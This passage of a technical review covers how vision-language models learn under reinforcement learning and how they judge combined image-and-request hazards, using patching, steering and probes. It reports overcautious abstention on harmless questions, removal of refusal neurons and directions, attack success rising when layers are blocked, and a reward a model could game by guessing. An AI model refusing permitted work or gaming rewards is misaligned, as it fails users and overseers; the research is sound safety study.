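The paper's table shows that the model kept most of its gains with the late block frozen. It kept six of the eight points gained on vision-to-reasoning, all eight on reasoning, and 1.4 of the 1.6 on MathVista. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that freezing the late layers eliminates the improvements.

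The MathVerse results fit the claim better, since the score with the late block frozen fell below its starting point. However, freezing the early block lowered the score slightly more. On MathVision, ordinary reinforcement learning made the model worse, so there was no gain for freezing to prevent. The strongest evidence that any block matters is the vision score of 25 with the middle block frozen, 8 points below the unfrozen run. Even that evidence is weak, because there were only 100 questions and apparently one run per condition.

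The freezing experiment also seems to have used a smaller model than the other tests. AIcell's *Frankenstein-IN*, the model card for the SFT checkpoint, lists the same scores as this experiment and gives Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the base model, while the code repository lists the 7-billion-parameter version for all experiments. The model card is probably right, because an SFT checkpoint trained with the same recipe scored 78 on reasoning in the merging tests and only 26 here. The 3-billion-parameter version has 36 language layers instead of 28, and the paper doesn't specify how the team divided them.

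The encoder could also have contributed to the gains. The team froze only the selected language layers and updated all other parameters normally, so the encoder could change in every run unless the original recipe froze it.

### Different layers can produce similar gains

Work on robots gives another reason to doubt that any particular layer has to change. In *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a controller that joins a vision-language model to a network that generates actions. Each part has 18 main layers. They trained one layer at a time and froze the rest of the controller, including its vision encoder.

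On five simulated tasks, training one late layer of the action network worked about as well as training every layer of both the action network and the language model. Several neighboring layers were also competitive. In one task, final success ranged from 88.0% to 95.3% depending on which action layer was trained, and from 48.7% to 92.9% across the language layers. The choice of layer clearly mattered in the language model, but many different layers could support learning. Two auxiliary networks were also trained and helped choose actions, though the controller improved when it was tested without them.

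Jia and colleagues also found that training one layer changed the attention patterns in later, frozen layers, because those layers received different inputs. In all three recipes, reinforcement learning increased attention from reasoning tokens to visual tokens, mainly in later layers. This increase could therefore be due to changed weights in those layers or to changed inputs from earlier ones.

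The hole-counting experiments described earlier show that some useful changes happen before the late layers. Zhang and colleagues probed Qwen2.5-VL-3B at layer 17, about halfway through the language model, and at the last layer. Probe accuracy rose from 80.6% at both layers to 91.7% at layer 17 and 85.6% at the last layer. Information flows forward through the layers, so changes to late weights can't have caused the improvement at layer 17.

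The team then tested whether more attention to the image could by itself improve answers, without any training. They added a constant $\lambda$ to the attention scores of image tokens before the softmax, which multiplies their weight relative to text tokens by $e^\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, the relative weight rises by about 65%. Doing this in the later half of the layers raised hole-counting accuracy from 28.9% to 33.9%, while doing it in shallow layers raised it to 31.7%. Attention to the image therefore seems to matter, but the two results differ by only four of the 180 test images, which is weak evidence that the effect is specific to later layers.

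Reinforcement learning can leave the language model unchanged. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a setup that trains only the adapter between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model. Any change in the language model's answers must come from the visual tokens the adapter produces.

### Transferring an update learned from text

Reinforcement learning on text can also improve visual reasoning. In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on written mathematics problems, then transferred part of the weight change to composite models with matching language layers. They did not change the encoders or connectors.

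For one weight matrix, let $V$ be the composite model's weights, $B$ the text model's weights before reinforcement learning and $R$ its weights afterwards. Ordinary merging moves $V$ part of the way toward $R$, which mixes two differences:

$$R - V = (B - V) + (R - B)$$

Only $R - B$ comes from reinforcement learning. The team kept its leading direction and scaled it up to the size of the whole update:

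$$W = V + \lambda\left[(B - V) + \lVert R-B\rVert_F\,u_1v_1^\top\right]$$

They set $\lambda = 0.05$. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three tests require mathematical reasoning about images, while OCRBench tests reading text and POPE tests object recognition.

| Test | Original | Whole update | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 75.0% | 76.7% | 81.0% |
| MathVerse | 42.0% | 45.3% | 52.0% |
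| MathVision | 37.5% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| OCRBench | 78.6% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| POPE | 86.9% | 86.3% | 86.8% |

Reasoning improved substantially, while text reading and object recognition barely changed. Random directions of the same size lowered the average MathVista score to 74.1%, so the direction mattered. Transferring the leading direction beat transferring the whole update in 12 of 15 comparisons across three composite models and five benchmarks. Idefics2, an older model, benefited much less, and two of its five scores were slightly lower than with the whole update.

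The update's structure partly matches what Li and colleagues found. In a typical matrix, the leading direction made up 13% of the update's squared size in the early third of the layers, 22% in the middle third and 19% in the late third. These shares don't show which layers produced the gain, because Ji and colleagues transferred changes at every depth and compared types of matrix, not early and late layers. Their scaling also amplified the leading direction most in the early layers. Without this matrix-by-matrix scaling, the best MathVista score was 78.5%.

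### Better encoder features and better reasoning

Song and colleagues found that the vision encoder had better features after reinforcement learning than after SFT, while Li and colleagues found no consistent improvement in vision. Both findings can be true because the two teams compared different things.

| | Song and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reinforcement learning or DPO against SFT | Reinforcement learning against the SFT checkpoint it started from |
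| Training signal | Mainly preferences between full answers | Mainly rewards for correct final answers |
| Data | General, scientific and document questions in the DPO runs | Visual tasks and mathematics |
| Measurement | Probes on features | The model's answers |

The encoder could improve without raising the vision score, since the language model may not use the new information. A vision score based on 100 questions could also easily miss an effect as small as the two-point advantage on ImageNet. That advantage is measured against SFT rather than the encoder's starting point.

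Preferences about descriptions may also reward visual details that don't affect a mathematics reward, such as the color of a diagram, which is usually irrelevant to calculating an angle. The two studies differed in reward, data and measurement, so they can't show which difference matters most. A useful next step would be to run the same feature probes on the encoders from the three recipes, before and after reinforcement learning, using the checkpoints that are already public.

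### Why reinforcement learning preserves more prior knowledge

An encoder may do better after reinforcement learning than after SFT only because SFT damages it more. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, an ICLR 2026 paper, supports this for the composite model as a whole. It describes teaching Qwen2.5-VL models to solve jigsaw puzzles, a task chosen because it was absent from existing pretraining data. SFT taught the task quickly but caused severe forgetting, while reinforcement learning was slower and preserved prior knowledge.

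The paper attributes the difference mainly to the training answers. To a first approximation, a small SFT step of size $\eta$ on a new answer $y$ changes the log-probability of an old answer $y'$ by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x',q') \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x',q') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,q)$$

The effect depends on the size of the two gradients and whether they point in compatible directions. When training raises a word's log-probability, the gradient on the word's raw score is only 0.1 if the model already gives the word a probability of 0.9, but 0.99 if the probability is 0.01. SFT often trains on unfamiliar wording, whereas reinforcement learning trains on answers sampled from the model itself, so most of their words are already fairly probable.

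A further experiment separated the effect of the training answers from that of the algorithm. SFT on answers that simulated those sampled during reinforcement learning preserved prior knowledge better while still teaching the new task quickly. The transfer experiments are consistent with this result. Transferring the leading direction of a text model's update instead of the whole update gained 0.9 points on MathVista after training on fixed SFT answers, 2.6 points after distillation on the model's own answers, and 4.3 points after reinforcement learning.

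This could help explain why the GRPO encoder did better than the SFT encoder in Song and colleagues' experiments. It explains their DPO results less well, because DPO, like SFT, used ready-made answers. The jigsaw study measured what the whole model retained, so testing this explanation would require probing the encoder's features after SFT on both kinds of answer.

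## Why models see a hazard and still call it safe

Some hazards come only from combining an image with a request. A request to light the candles on a birthday cake is harmless, and so is a photograph of a party table with an oxygen tank beside it, but together they are dangerous. A composite model can warn about the danger only if it detects the tank and connects it with the candles.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, found that models more often fail to connect the hazard to the request. Three models judged unsafe combinations like this one to be safe in 78 cases, and in 61 of those the model correctly answered a direct question about the hazard. The team traced the failure to a step inside the language model that adds information from the image to the model's representation of the request's words.

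### Pairs that differ in one detail

The team built SSU-Bench, a benchmark of 117 input pairs. In each of the 57 text pairs, the photograph is the same and the request differs by one word, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" the railing at a cliff edge. In each of the 60 image pairs, the request is the same and one small region of the image differs. For example, an apple turns moldy, or the sweet on a child's saucer becomes a detergent pod. The edited region typically covers less than 3% of the image, and every pixel outside it is identical, so any difference between the model's internal states for the two images must come from the edit.

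The models were Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The instruction told them not to carry out the request, only to answer "Yes" if the combination was safe and "No" if it wasn't. The team read the verdict from the raw scores $\ell$ for those two words:

$$z = \ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}}, \qquad P_{\text{safe}} = \sigma(z)$$

A model gets a pair right only if $P_{\text{safe}}$ is above 0.5 for the safe input and below 0.5 for the unsafe one. Each image pair also has a perception question about the edited detail, such as whether there is an oxygen tank next to the table.

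| Image pairs (60) | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safety verdicts correct | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Both perception answers correct | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Unsafe image judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of those, perception answer correct for the unsafe image | 19 | 30 | 12 |

The correct perception answer for an unsafe image is always "Yes", so a model that tends to say yes would look more perceptive than it is. But in 54 of the 61 cases, the model also correctly answered "No" for the safe image. Correct perception was almost always needed for a correct verdict, but it was far from enough. The models gave correct verdicts on 65 of the 147 pairs they perceived correctly, and on only one of the 33 they didn't.

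The perception question directs the model to the hazard by naming it. A correct answer therefore shows that the visual tokens contained the tank and that the language model could retrieve it, but not that the model registered the tank while judging the request about candles. These encoders don't receive the question, so a better encoder was not needed in most of the 61 cases. In the other 17, the detail may have been missing from the features, or the language model may have failed to retrieve it.

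*VLSU*, a larger benchmark with 8,187 samples, gives a lower estimate of how often models fail only at combining the image and text. The 11 models tested were more than 90% accurate when the image or the text alone gave a clear signal, but 20% to 55% accurate when they had to combine the two. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly on their own. The two estimates measure different things, because models in *VLSU* have to judge how safe each part is, which is harder than confirming a detail that the question names.

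Refusal rates alone can also mislead, because a model may refuse for the wrong reason. *SAVeS* (2026) reports that a LLaVA model, shown a scene with laundry pods, refused the request but cited a hazard that didn't match the scene. Adding decoy circles to a safe image made Qwen3-VL-32B refuse. SSU-Bench partly guards against this, because a model that refuses for an unrelated reason will usually refuse both inputs in a pair and so fail it.

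Some SSU-Bench pairs don't depend on both parts. Gemma-3 judged 23 of the 60 unsafe images to be unsafe even without a request, and Qwen2.5-VL got 23 text pairs right without the image and 43 with it. The team repeated its main tracing analysis without such pairs, and the results hardly changed.

### Three stages from image to verdict

The team used activation patching to find where the verdict forms. They copied internal states from the run on the safe input into the run on the unsafe one, at chosen positions and one layer at a time. They measured the effect with the recovery formula from the first section, using $P_{\text{safe}}$ as the score. If $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.9 for the safe input and 0.1 for the unsafe one, and patching raises the unsafe score to 0.7, the recovery is 0.75. The team patched only pairs the model had judged correctly (94 text pairs and 66 image pairs over the three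 models), so the results describe how a correct verdict forms.

In the early layers, much of the information behind the verdict is in the edited region's tokens. These make up 4% to 6% of the visual tokens, and patching them gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, against at most 0.02 for the same number of random visual tokens. Patching all the visual tokens gave 0.79 to 0.90, so part of the evidence lies outside the region. This happens because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. In InternVL3, patching the rest of the image gave slightly higher recovery than patching the region (0.42 against 0.34).

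In the middle layers, recovery shifts to the text after the image (the request and the formatting tokens that follow it), where it peaks at 0.59 to 0.94. This text is the same for both images, so its states can differ only because of information from the image.

The last stage is at the final input token, from which the model predicts "Yes" or "No". Patching this token has almost no effect before a certain layer, but from that layer on it restores 91% to 96% of the safe verdict. For image pairs, that layer is 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL, 18 of 28 in InternVL3 and 26 of 48 in Gemma-3. Text pairs go through the same stages, starting from the changed word, and the layer differs by at most one in each model.

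Patching shows where the evidence is, but not how it gets there. To trace its path, the team blocked attention between chosen positions over a few neighboring layers and measured how much of the gap in $z$ between the safe and unsafe inputs remained.

| Blocked connection (image pairs) | Gap remaining |
|---|---|
| From the final token to the image | At least 92% |
| From the text after the image to the image | 24–56% |
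| From the final token to the text after the image | 32–73% |

Blocking the final token's attention to the image made little difference to the verdict, even when the team blocked it in every layer at once. The tokens of the request attend to the image, and the final token gets the image information by attending to them. An experimenter who looked only at attention from the final token could wrongly conclude that the image played no part in the verdict.

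Answers to perception questions reached the final token at nearly the same layers, so this route is not specific to safety. The handoff also stayed within one layer on 46 text pairs that the team wrote after finalizing its methods, and on MSSBench, an existing benchmark whose paired photographs are not edits of each other. The MSSBench result is limited to the pairs that each model judged correctly, which ranged from 72 to 191 out of 600.

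### One direction for words and images

At the handoff layer, the difference between a safe and an unsafe verdict lies mostly along one direction in the final token's state. The team estimated it as the average difference over $N$ correctly judged pairs:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^s - a_i^u\right)$$

Here $a_i^s$ and $a_i^u$ are the final token's states for the two inputs of pair $i$. The average used to test each pair excluded that pair. Adding $\Delta$ to the state of an unsafe input restored the safe verdict about as fully as patching in the pair's own safe state. Random directions of the same length recovered at most 5%.

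A direction estimated from text pairs changed the verdicts on image pairs, and vice versa. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92, about as high as the similarity between directions estimated from two halves of the same set. The model therefore represents a changed word and a changed photograph in much the same way before it answers.

The models seem to form a verdict of safe or unsafe first and turn it into a word afterwards. To check whether the direction simply meant "Yes" as opposed to "No", the team reversed the instruction so that "Yes" meant unsafe. Adding the original $\Delta$ at the handoff layer still pushed verdicts toward safe, which was now "No", in all 65 pairs tested in Qwen2.5-VL and 45 of 47 in Gemma-3. (InternVL3 followed the reversed instruction too poorly to test.) A few layers later, the same direction pushed toward "Yes" instead.

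The direction is also close to necessary. Removing it in the five layers around the handoff left at most 28% of the gap between safe and unsafe verdicts. Removing the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" at the output left at least 98% of the gap.

The direction's importance in ordinary conversation is less clear. When the models had no safety instruction, pushing their states strongly toward unsafe raised the share of answers with a warning from 42–53% to 60–82%. Pushing them in random directions gave 46–48%. These shares combine answers about safe and unsafe images, so the models may have warned more often without becoming more accurate.

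*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports a related problem. Refusal directions found with text alone also worked on inputs with images, and in most layers they raised refusals more for unsafe inputs than for safe ones. But using them in the layers where they had the strongest effect could also make models refuse safe requests. This would be expected if the directions determine whether a model refuses but carry no information about which image contains the hazard.

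### Where a perceived hazard drops out

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues examined 59 pairs of images in which the model judged both images safe, even though it answered the perception question correctly for the unsafe one. They measured how far the model's internal states moved between the safe and the unsafe image, along the average direction of movement for correctly judged pairs. A value of 1 would equal the average movement in those pairs.

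| States and question | Correctly judged pairs | Perceived but missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Edited region, safety question | 0.55–0.62 | 0.63–0.79 |
| Text after the image, safety question | 0.89–0.92 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Text after the image, perception question | 0.93–0.94 | 0.75–0.85 |

When a model misses a hazard it can perceive, its representation of the edited region changes as much as usual, but little of that change reaches the request. If the question names the hazard, most of the change reaches it. The text also attended less to the edited region in image pairs where the model missed the hazard. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, this was true of the safe image as well, so the scene and the request seem to determine where the text attends, whether or not a hazard is present.

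The measurement at the edited region is the least reliable. Only the unsafe image in each pair has an edit blended into it, so a direction shared by moldy apples and oxygen tanks could partly reflect traces of editing. The perception answers don't depend on that measurement, and they also indicate that the detail was available to the model.

### Strengthening the weak step

If too little information from the relevant part of the image reaches the request, increasing attention to that part should correct some of the wrong verdicts. The team first multiplied the attention weights from the text to the known location of each edit by 16, which recovered 19 of the 59 missed hazards. Boosting attention to the same number of random visual tokens recovered 10.

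They then developed a method that doesn't need the location. It estimates how far each visual token would push the text toward unsafe if the attention heads read only that token, picks the top 10%, and multiplies their attention weights by 32 before normalization. If those tokens had received 1% of a head's attention, they would now receive

$$\frac{32 \times 0.01}{0.99 + 32 \times 0.01} \approx 24\%$$

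The table gives totals for the three models. The team chose the main method's settings on half of the pairs and tested them on the other half.

| Method | Missed hazards recovered (of 59) | Pairs judged correctly (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 66 |
| Boost the top-scoring visual tokens | 32 | 93 |
| Boost random visual tokens | 14 | 74 |
| Boost all visual tokens | 12 | 77 |
| Require a higher $z$ to count as safe | 18 | 78 |
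| Push every input toward unsafe along $\Delta$ | 14 | 66 |

Because the method picks tokens that push the model toward answering "unsafe", it could work just by making the model more likely to call any image unsafe. A comparison with a stricter threshold suggests that this is only part of the effect. The threshold caused 12 new false alarms among 142 safe images and the boost caused 15, but the boost recovered far more hazards. Applying the boost in later layers recovered only one hazard, which supports the team's account of where the loss occurs.

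However, the gain is uneven, with InternVL3 accounting for 18 of the 32 recovered hazards. On MSSBench, the boost raised the three models' combined number of correctly judged pairs from 370 to 614 out of 1,800, which is still only about a third. The number of safe images judged unsafe also rose, from 70 to 127.

The team tested the boost only on yes/no verdicts. Ordinary answers can fail in a similar way, as in an example from *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026). A user in an unfamiliar building asks where the elevator is, and the photograph shows flames. The model suggests looking on the right side of the hallway and doesn't mention the flames. It made two errors, because it failed to connect the flames with the request and also guessed the elevator's location. We don't yet know whether more attention to the flames would have changed such an answer.

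### Safety neurons for text and images

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for shared safety mechanisms at a finer scale by searching ten models for individual neurons that cause refusals. A neuron here is a single number in a layer's activations. They replaced each candidate's value with its average on harmless inputs and measured how much less likely the model became to open with a refusal. They then compared this drop with the drop for 300 control neurons. Because other neurons can compensate when one is silenced, they repeated the search up to twice more with the confirmed neurons switched off.

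They found 48 to 130 such neurons per model with harmful written requests, but zero to nine with harmful images and a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown.

Removing the neurons found with text lowered refusals of harmful written requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmful images with the neutral request by 20 points. Removing the few neurons found with images changed refusals of the written requests by about one point and had inconsistent effects on refusals of the images. Refusals of harmful images therefore seem to depend partly on the same neurons as refusals of text, which fits well with a shared verdict direction.

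That direction could also exist even though there are almost no image neurons. Suppose a direction spreads its weight equally over 5,000 neurons. Silencing one of them removes at most a tiny part of the signal, so testing neurons one at a time would find nothing, even if removing the whole direction would reverse the verdict.

Li and colleagues go further and conclude that safety for text occupies about five directions, while safety for images needs at least 50. Their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B don't support this well. The table shows how far refusals of harmful images fell, in percentage points, after they removed the directions that best separated harmful images from safe ones.

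| Directions removed | Fall in refusals | Fall with random directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 50 | 53 | 25 | 28 |

Removing one direction produced nearly all of the effect beyond what removing random directions produced. The total effect kept growing as more directions were removed, mostly because removing more random directions also lowered refusals. In three Qwen3-VL models, the effect grew between five and 50 directions, but the paper gives no comparison with random directions for those models.

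These figures also rely on counting refusals by keyword, which can mistake a change in wording for a change in the decision. Removing the text neurons from Qwen3.5-9B reduced refusals by 30.5 points when counted by keyword, but by only 7.5 points when a judge model read the answers.

The same study suggests that newer models are less vulnerable to the mere presence of an image than LLaVA-1.5 was. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% of harmful written requests without an image and 98.5% with a blank one. These were clear cases, because the team kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as text. Many models still refused harmful photographs less often than harmful words. With the neutral request, InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of harmful photographs but 89.2% of images that contained the harmful request as text.

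### When caution hides a visible answer

A model can also refuse to answer a harmless question about something it can see. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three models ordinary questions about images, with either a normal instruction or one to be safe and cautious and abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Qwen3-VL-8B never abstained with the normal instruction, but with the cautious one it abstained on 28% to 56% of questions, depending on the test. "Safety" in this study means the cautious instruction. The models' weights didn't change, so the results don't show what safety training does.

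To test whether the image still mattered when a model abstained, they compared the score of the first word of its response with the original image and with a heavily blurred one:

$$V_l = z_l^{\text{clean}} - z_l^{\text{blurred}}$$

Here $l$ is the layer at which they read the score. The image continued to affect this score, and they conclude that visual evidence is still present when the model abstains. But the first word of an abstention might be "Not", as in "Not visible". If blurring the image changes the score of "Not", this shows that the image affects whether the model abstains, but it doesn't show that the model has the answer. In two of the three models, the image's influence also weakened in the deeper layers when the model abstained.

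Their intervention is more informative. They computed the average difference between the states of abstaining and answering models, then subtracted it while the model ran with the cautious instruction.

| Model | Test | Abstained | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VQA-v2 | 32% → 9% | 63% → 81% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GQA | 28% → 5% | 53% → 63% | 19% → 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | POPE | 56% → 1% | 41% → 68% | 3% → 33% |
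| Phi-3-Vision | VQA-v2 | 44% → 33% | 34% → 39% | 22% → 28% |
| Phi-3-Vision | GQA | 40% → 30% | 33% → 45% | 27% → 25% |
| Phi-3-Vision | POPE | 36% → 10% | 55% → 85% | 9% → 5% |

For Qwen3-VL on VQA-v2 and Phi-3-Vision on POPE, the extra answers were mostly correct, so these models probably had the visual information they needed. On POPE's yes/no questions, however, Qwen3-VL's correct answers rose by 27 points and its wrong answers by 30, which is no better than guessing. Many of its abstentions there may have reflected real uncertainty.

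The paper also gives no results for random directions of the same size. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a related study of refusals, includes that control and another that shuffles the labels. It also distinguishes two reasons a model may not answer a harmless question. The model may recognize that the image lacks the evidence, or it may wrongly apply a policy meant for harmful requests.

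### Where the studies agree and differ

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, blocked a few layers at a time and measured how often attacks designed to make models give harmful answers succeeded. Blocking layers 12–14 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B or 16–18 in LLaVA-OneVision made the attacks succeed much more often, so those layers appear to support refusals. The researchers' defense moved the states in the middle layers away from directions typical of attacks, which substantially reduced successful attacks but also modestly reduced general ability. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper gives two very different success rates, 45.7% and 22.0%, for the same attacks on the unprotected LLaVA-OneVision.

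All four studies place the decisive step inside the language model, but they disagree about the layers.

| Study | Failure studied | Where interventions mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues | Missing a hazard that depends on image and request | The request's reading of the image, up to the handoff at 54–70% of depth |
| Li and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | A small set of neurons, mostly in middle layers |
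| Fu and colleagues | Giving in to attacks | Middle layers |
| Gupta and Chakraborty | Abstaining from harmless questions | Late layers |

The four teams' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all intervened only in the language model and so could not have found a fault in the encoder or connector. The perception question does rule out an encoder fault for many of the missed hazards, but only for hazards that the question names.

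Two of the studies used the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Fu and colleagues found the largest effect at layers 12–14, while Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found the handoff at layer 20 of 28. An earlier stage is plausible for attacks because they often contain a harmful request that a model could recognize without combining it with the image. The late layers that mattered for abstention may be where the model turns a decision into the wording of an answer. No study has traced all three kinds of failure in one model, so this order is a guess.

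The studies also emphasize different parts of each layer. Fu and colleagues found that the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, mattered more than attention, whereas whether a model misses a hazard depends on attention carrying information from the image to the request. Both could be true, because a model needs attention to combine the evidence and may then use feed-forward blocks to classify it. However, Fu and colleagues' comparison was uneven, because they removed the feed-forward blocks entirely but only made the attention weights uniform.

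### What preference tuning could change

None of these studies compared a model before and after preference tuning, so they can't show whether tuning created the shared verdict direction or changed how reliably the request picked up information from the image. Freezing the encoder doesn't seem to explain the missed hazards. Gemma 3 and Muse Glimmer were trained with frozen encoders, while InternVL3's encoder was trained with its language model. When asked directly, all three models, along with Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 4, could confirm 77% to 92% of the hazards they had missed.

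The weak step is in the language model's layers, so preference tuning could in principle strengthen it while the encoder stays frozen. *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (2026) describes a reward that might do this. A judge model gives credit if the answer mentions a hazard from a prepared list and explains why it is dangerous in that situation. The judge never receives the image, so it relies on the list for what the scene contains.

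If nearly all the training images contained hazards, a model could earn this reward by guessing from the request, for example by warning about oxygen tanks whenever someone mentions candles. Pairs like those in SSU-Bench would make that strategy fail half the time, because both photographs in a pair come with the same request and the warning is right for only one.

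## How to tell which component caused a failure

Suppose someone asks a composite model whether the curtains in a photograph match the floral sofa. The curtains are floral too, but the model answers no. Its developers want to know whether to repair the encoder, the connector or the language model. They can choose from several tests, each of which establishes something different.

| Test | What the experimenter changes | What a clear result establishes |
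|---|---|---|
| Blank image | The input | Whether the answer depends on the image |
| Caption | The input, with text in place of the image | Whether the language model can answer once it has the facts in words |
| Probe | Nothing in the model | Whether the features contain a detail in an accessible form |
| Component swap | One component | Whether a different component would do better in this system |
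| Freezing | Which weights training can update | Whether the gain from training requires changes to those weights |
| Patching | Internal states during one run | Whether those states affect the answer |

### Replacing the image

If the model gives the same answer with a blank image, the photograph probably didn't determine the answer. This is common even when the answers are correct. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models from 2025 on six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model's encoder works well.

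The wording of the test also affects the result. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 questions about images that were missing. Its accuracy was lower in most categories when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked as if the image were there. An experimenter who removes the image and also changes the instruction can't tell which change affected the answer.

The choice of substitute also affects the result. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tried several substitutes on the 57 text pairs in their benchmark. The table shows how many pairs each model judged correctly.

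| Model | Original image | Caption | None | Plain gray | Image from a different pair (average of three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43 | 42 | 23 | 17 | 16.0 |
| InternVL3 | 39 | 38 | 16 | 23 | 16.7 |
| Gemma-3 | 28 | 24 | 10 | 12 | 13.0 |

A gray image lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by six pairs and raised InternVL3's by seven, compared with no image. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compares blank images with zero vectors, random vectors and repeated whitespace tokens, which can also replace a missing image. Using several substitutes is safer than relying on one.

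A single correct answer without the image may also be luck. Asadi and colleagues filtered three benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 74% to 77% of the questions. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time. The filter also tends to keep questions whose correct answer looks unlikely from the text. That may be why GPT-5.1, with the images restored, scored 15.4% on the filtered version of MicroVQA, a five-option microscopy test where guessing would average 20%.

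Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tried to reduce such coincidences by blurring each image in seven steps and counting only answers that never changed. On RePOPE, a yes/no test of whether objects are present, about half of the answers stayed the same throughout, and more than 90% of those were correct. The models may still have used the original images, because a model that answers "no" whenever it can't make out an object would keep all its original "no" answers, even if it had used the clear image to reach them.

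Giving the model an accurate caption of the image tests the language model. If the answer is still wrong, a better encoder alone won't fix the problem. If the answer is now right, the fault could be in the encoder, the connector or the language model's use of visual tokens. This test can mislead because the person writing the caption chooses which details to include. Someone who mentions floral curtains has picked one detail out of a whole room, which is part of the language model's job as well as the encoder's.

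Text can also be harder for a model to use than the image. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) gave three models the correct coordinates of the points in scatter plots. Accuracy rose substantially on tasks involving one or a few points, but generally fell on tasks that depended on relationships among many points, such as correlations.

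### Probing and patching

Tartaglini and colleagues also found that linear probes could recover the correct coordinates from the encoder even when the model's answer was wrong. They conclude that the failure occurs in the handoff from vision to language. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports a similar result for diagrams, where every tested property could be recovered from a single encoder state. But as Tartaglini and colleagues note, a probe may rely on features the model doesn't use. It can show that the encoder captured a detail, but not where the rest of the model failed.

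Zhou and colleagues combined probing with patching to test whether models use what a probe finds. They used pairs of images, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually gave the familiar count for both images. In about half of its errors on the edited images, a probe on the last prompt token gave the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer.

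The team then copied that token's state from the run on the edited image into the run on the ordinary one and measured how far the scores moved toward the edited count. At the last layer, the shift was 0.301, which is the full effect of the edit because the model computes its answer directly from that state. Copying the state at the input to layer 27 produced only 22% of that effect, while copying it just after that layer's attention step produced 75%. The earlier state therefore had little influence on its own, even though a probe could often read the count from it. This doesn't prove that the model never used the earlier state, because later layers can attend to the image tokens again, and those still came from the ordinary image.

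Patching has a trap of its own, which is that the copied states can create combinations that the model never produces naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example. Suppose a model has two features, and its natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first feature from the state $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives

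$$(1, 1), \qquad \sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$$

which lies outside the disc. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But it could also trigger a computation that ordinary inputs never do, so the patch might produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

To study how often an intervention succeeds through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four text-only language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt. The researchers then used an optimizer to find the best direction for an intervention on a pronoun task. Of the intervention's successes, 81% to 100% relied mainly on planted pathways of the kinds that drove individual neurons outside their usual range.

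In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions depended on such out-of-range activity, and none did when the experimenters copied a whole state. Copying whole states therefore seems safer than searching for a direction. However, the check detected at most 2.6% of planted pathways that kept each neuron within its usual range but combined the neurons' values in an unusual way. Liu and Chen also didn't test models that take images.

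Experimenters must also choose what to patch and where. A second image works better than random noise, because noise damages information without supplying the opposite fact. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues added noise to the visual tokens of unsafe images, the verdict changed to safe in only 28 of 66 pairs. Location matters because encoders spread information across image patches. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) found in *Where To Look?* that the visual tokens with the strongest effects often lie outside the relevant object. Patching only the curtains could therefore have little effect even if the encoder's output contains their pattern.

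### Swapping and freezing

A developer might replace the encoder and see whether the answer improves. The trap here is that the connector was trained for the old encoder. Suppose the new encoder produces exactly the same features in a different order, $z' = Qz$. No information is lost, but the old connector $P$ now receives each number in the wrong place. A new connector can undo the change completely:

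$$P'(z') = P(Q^{-1}z')$$

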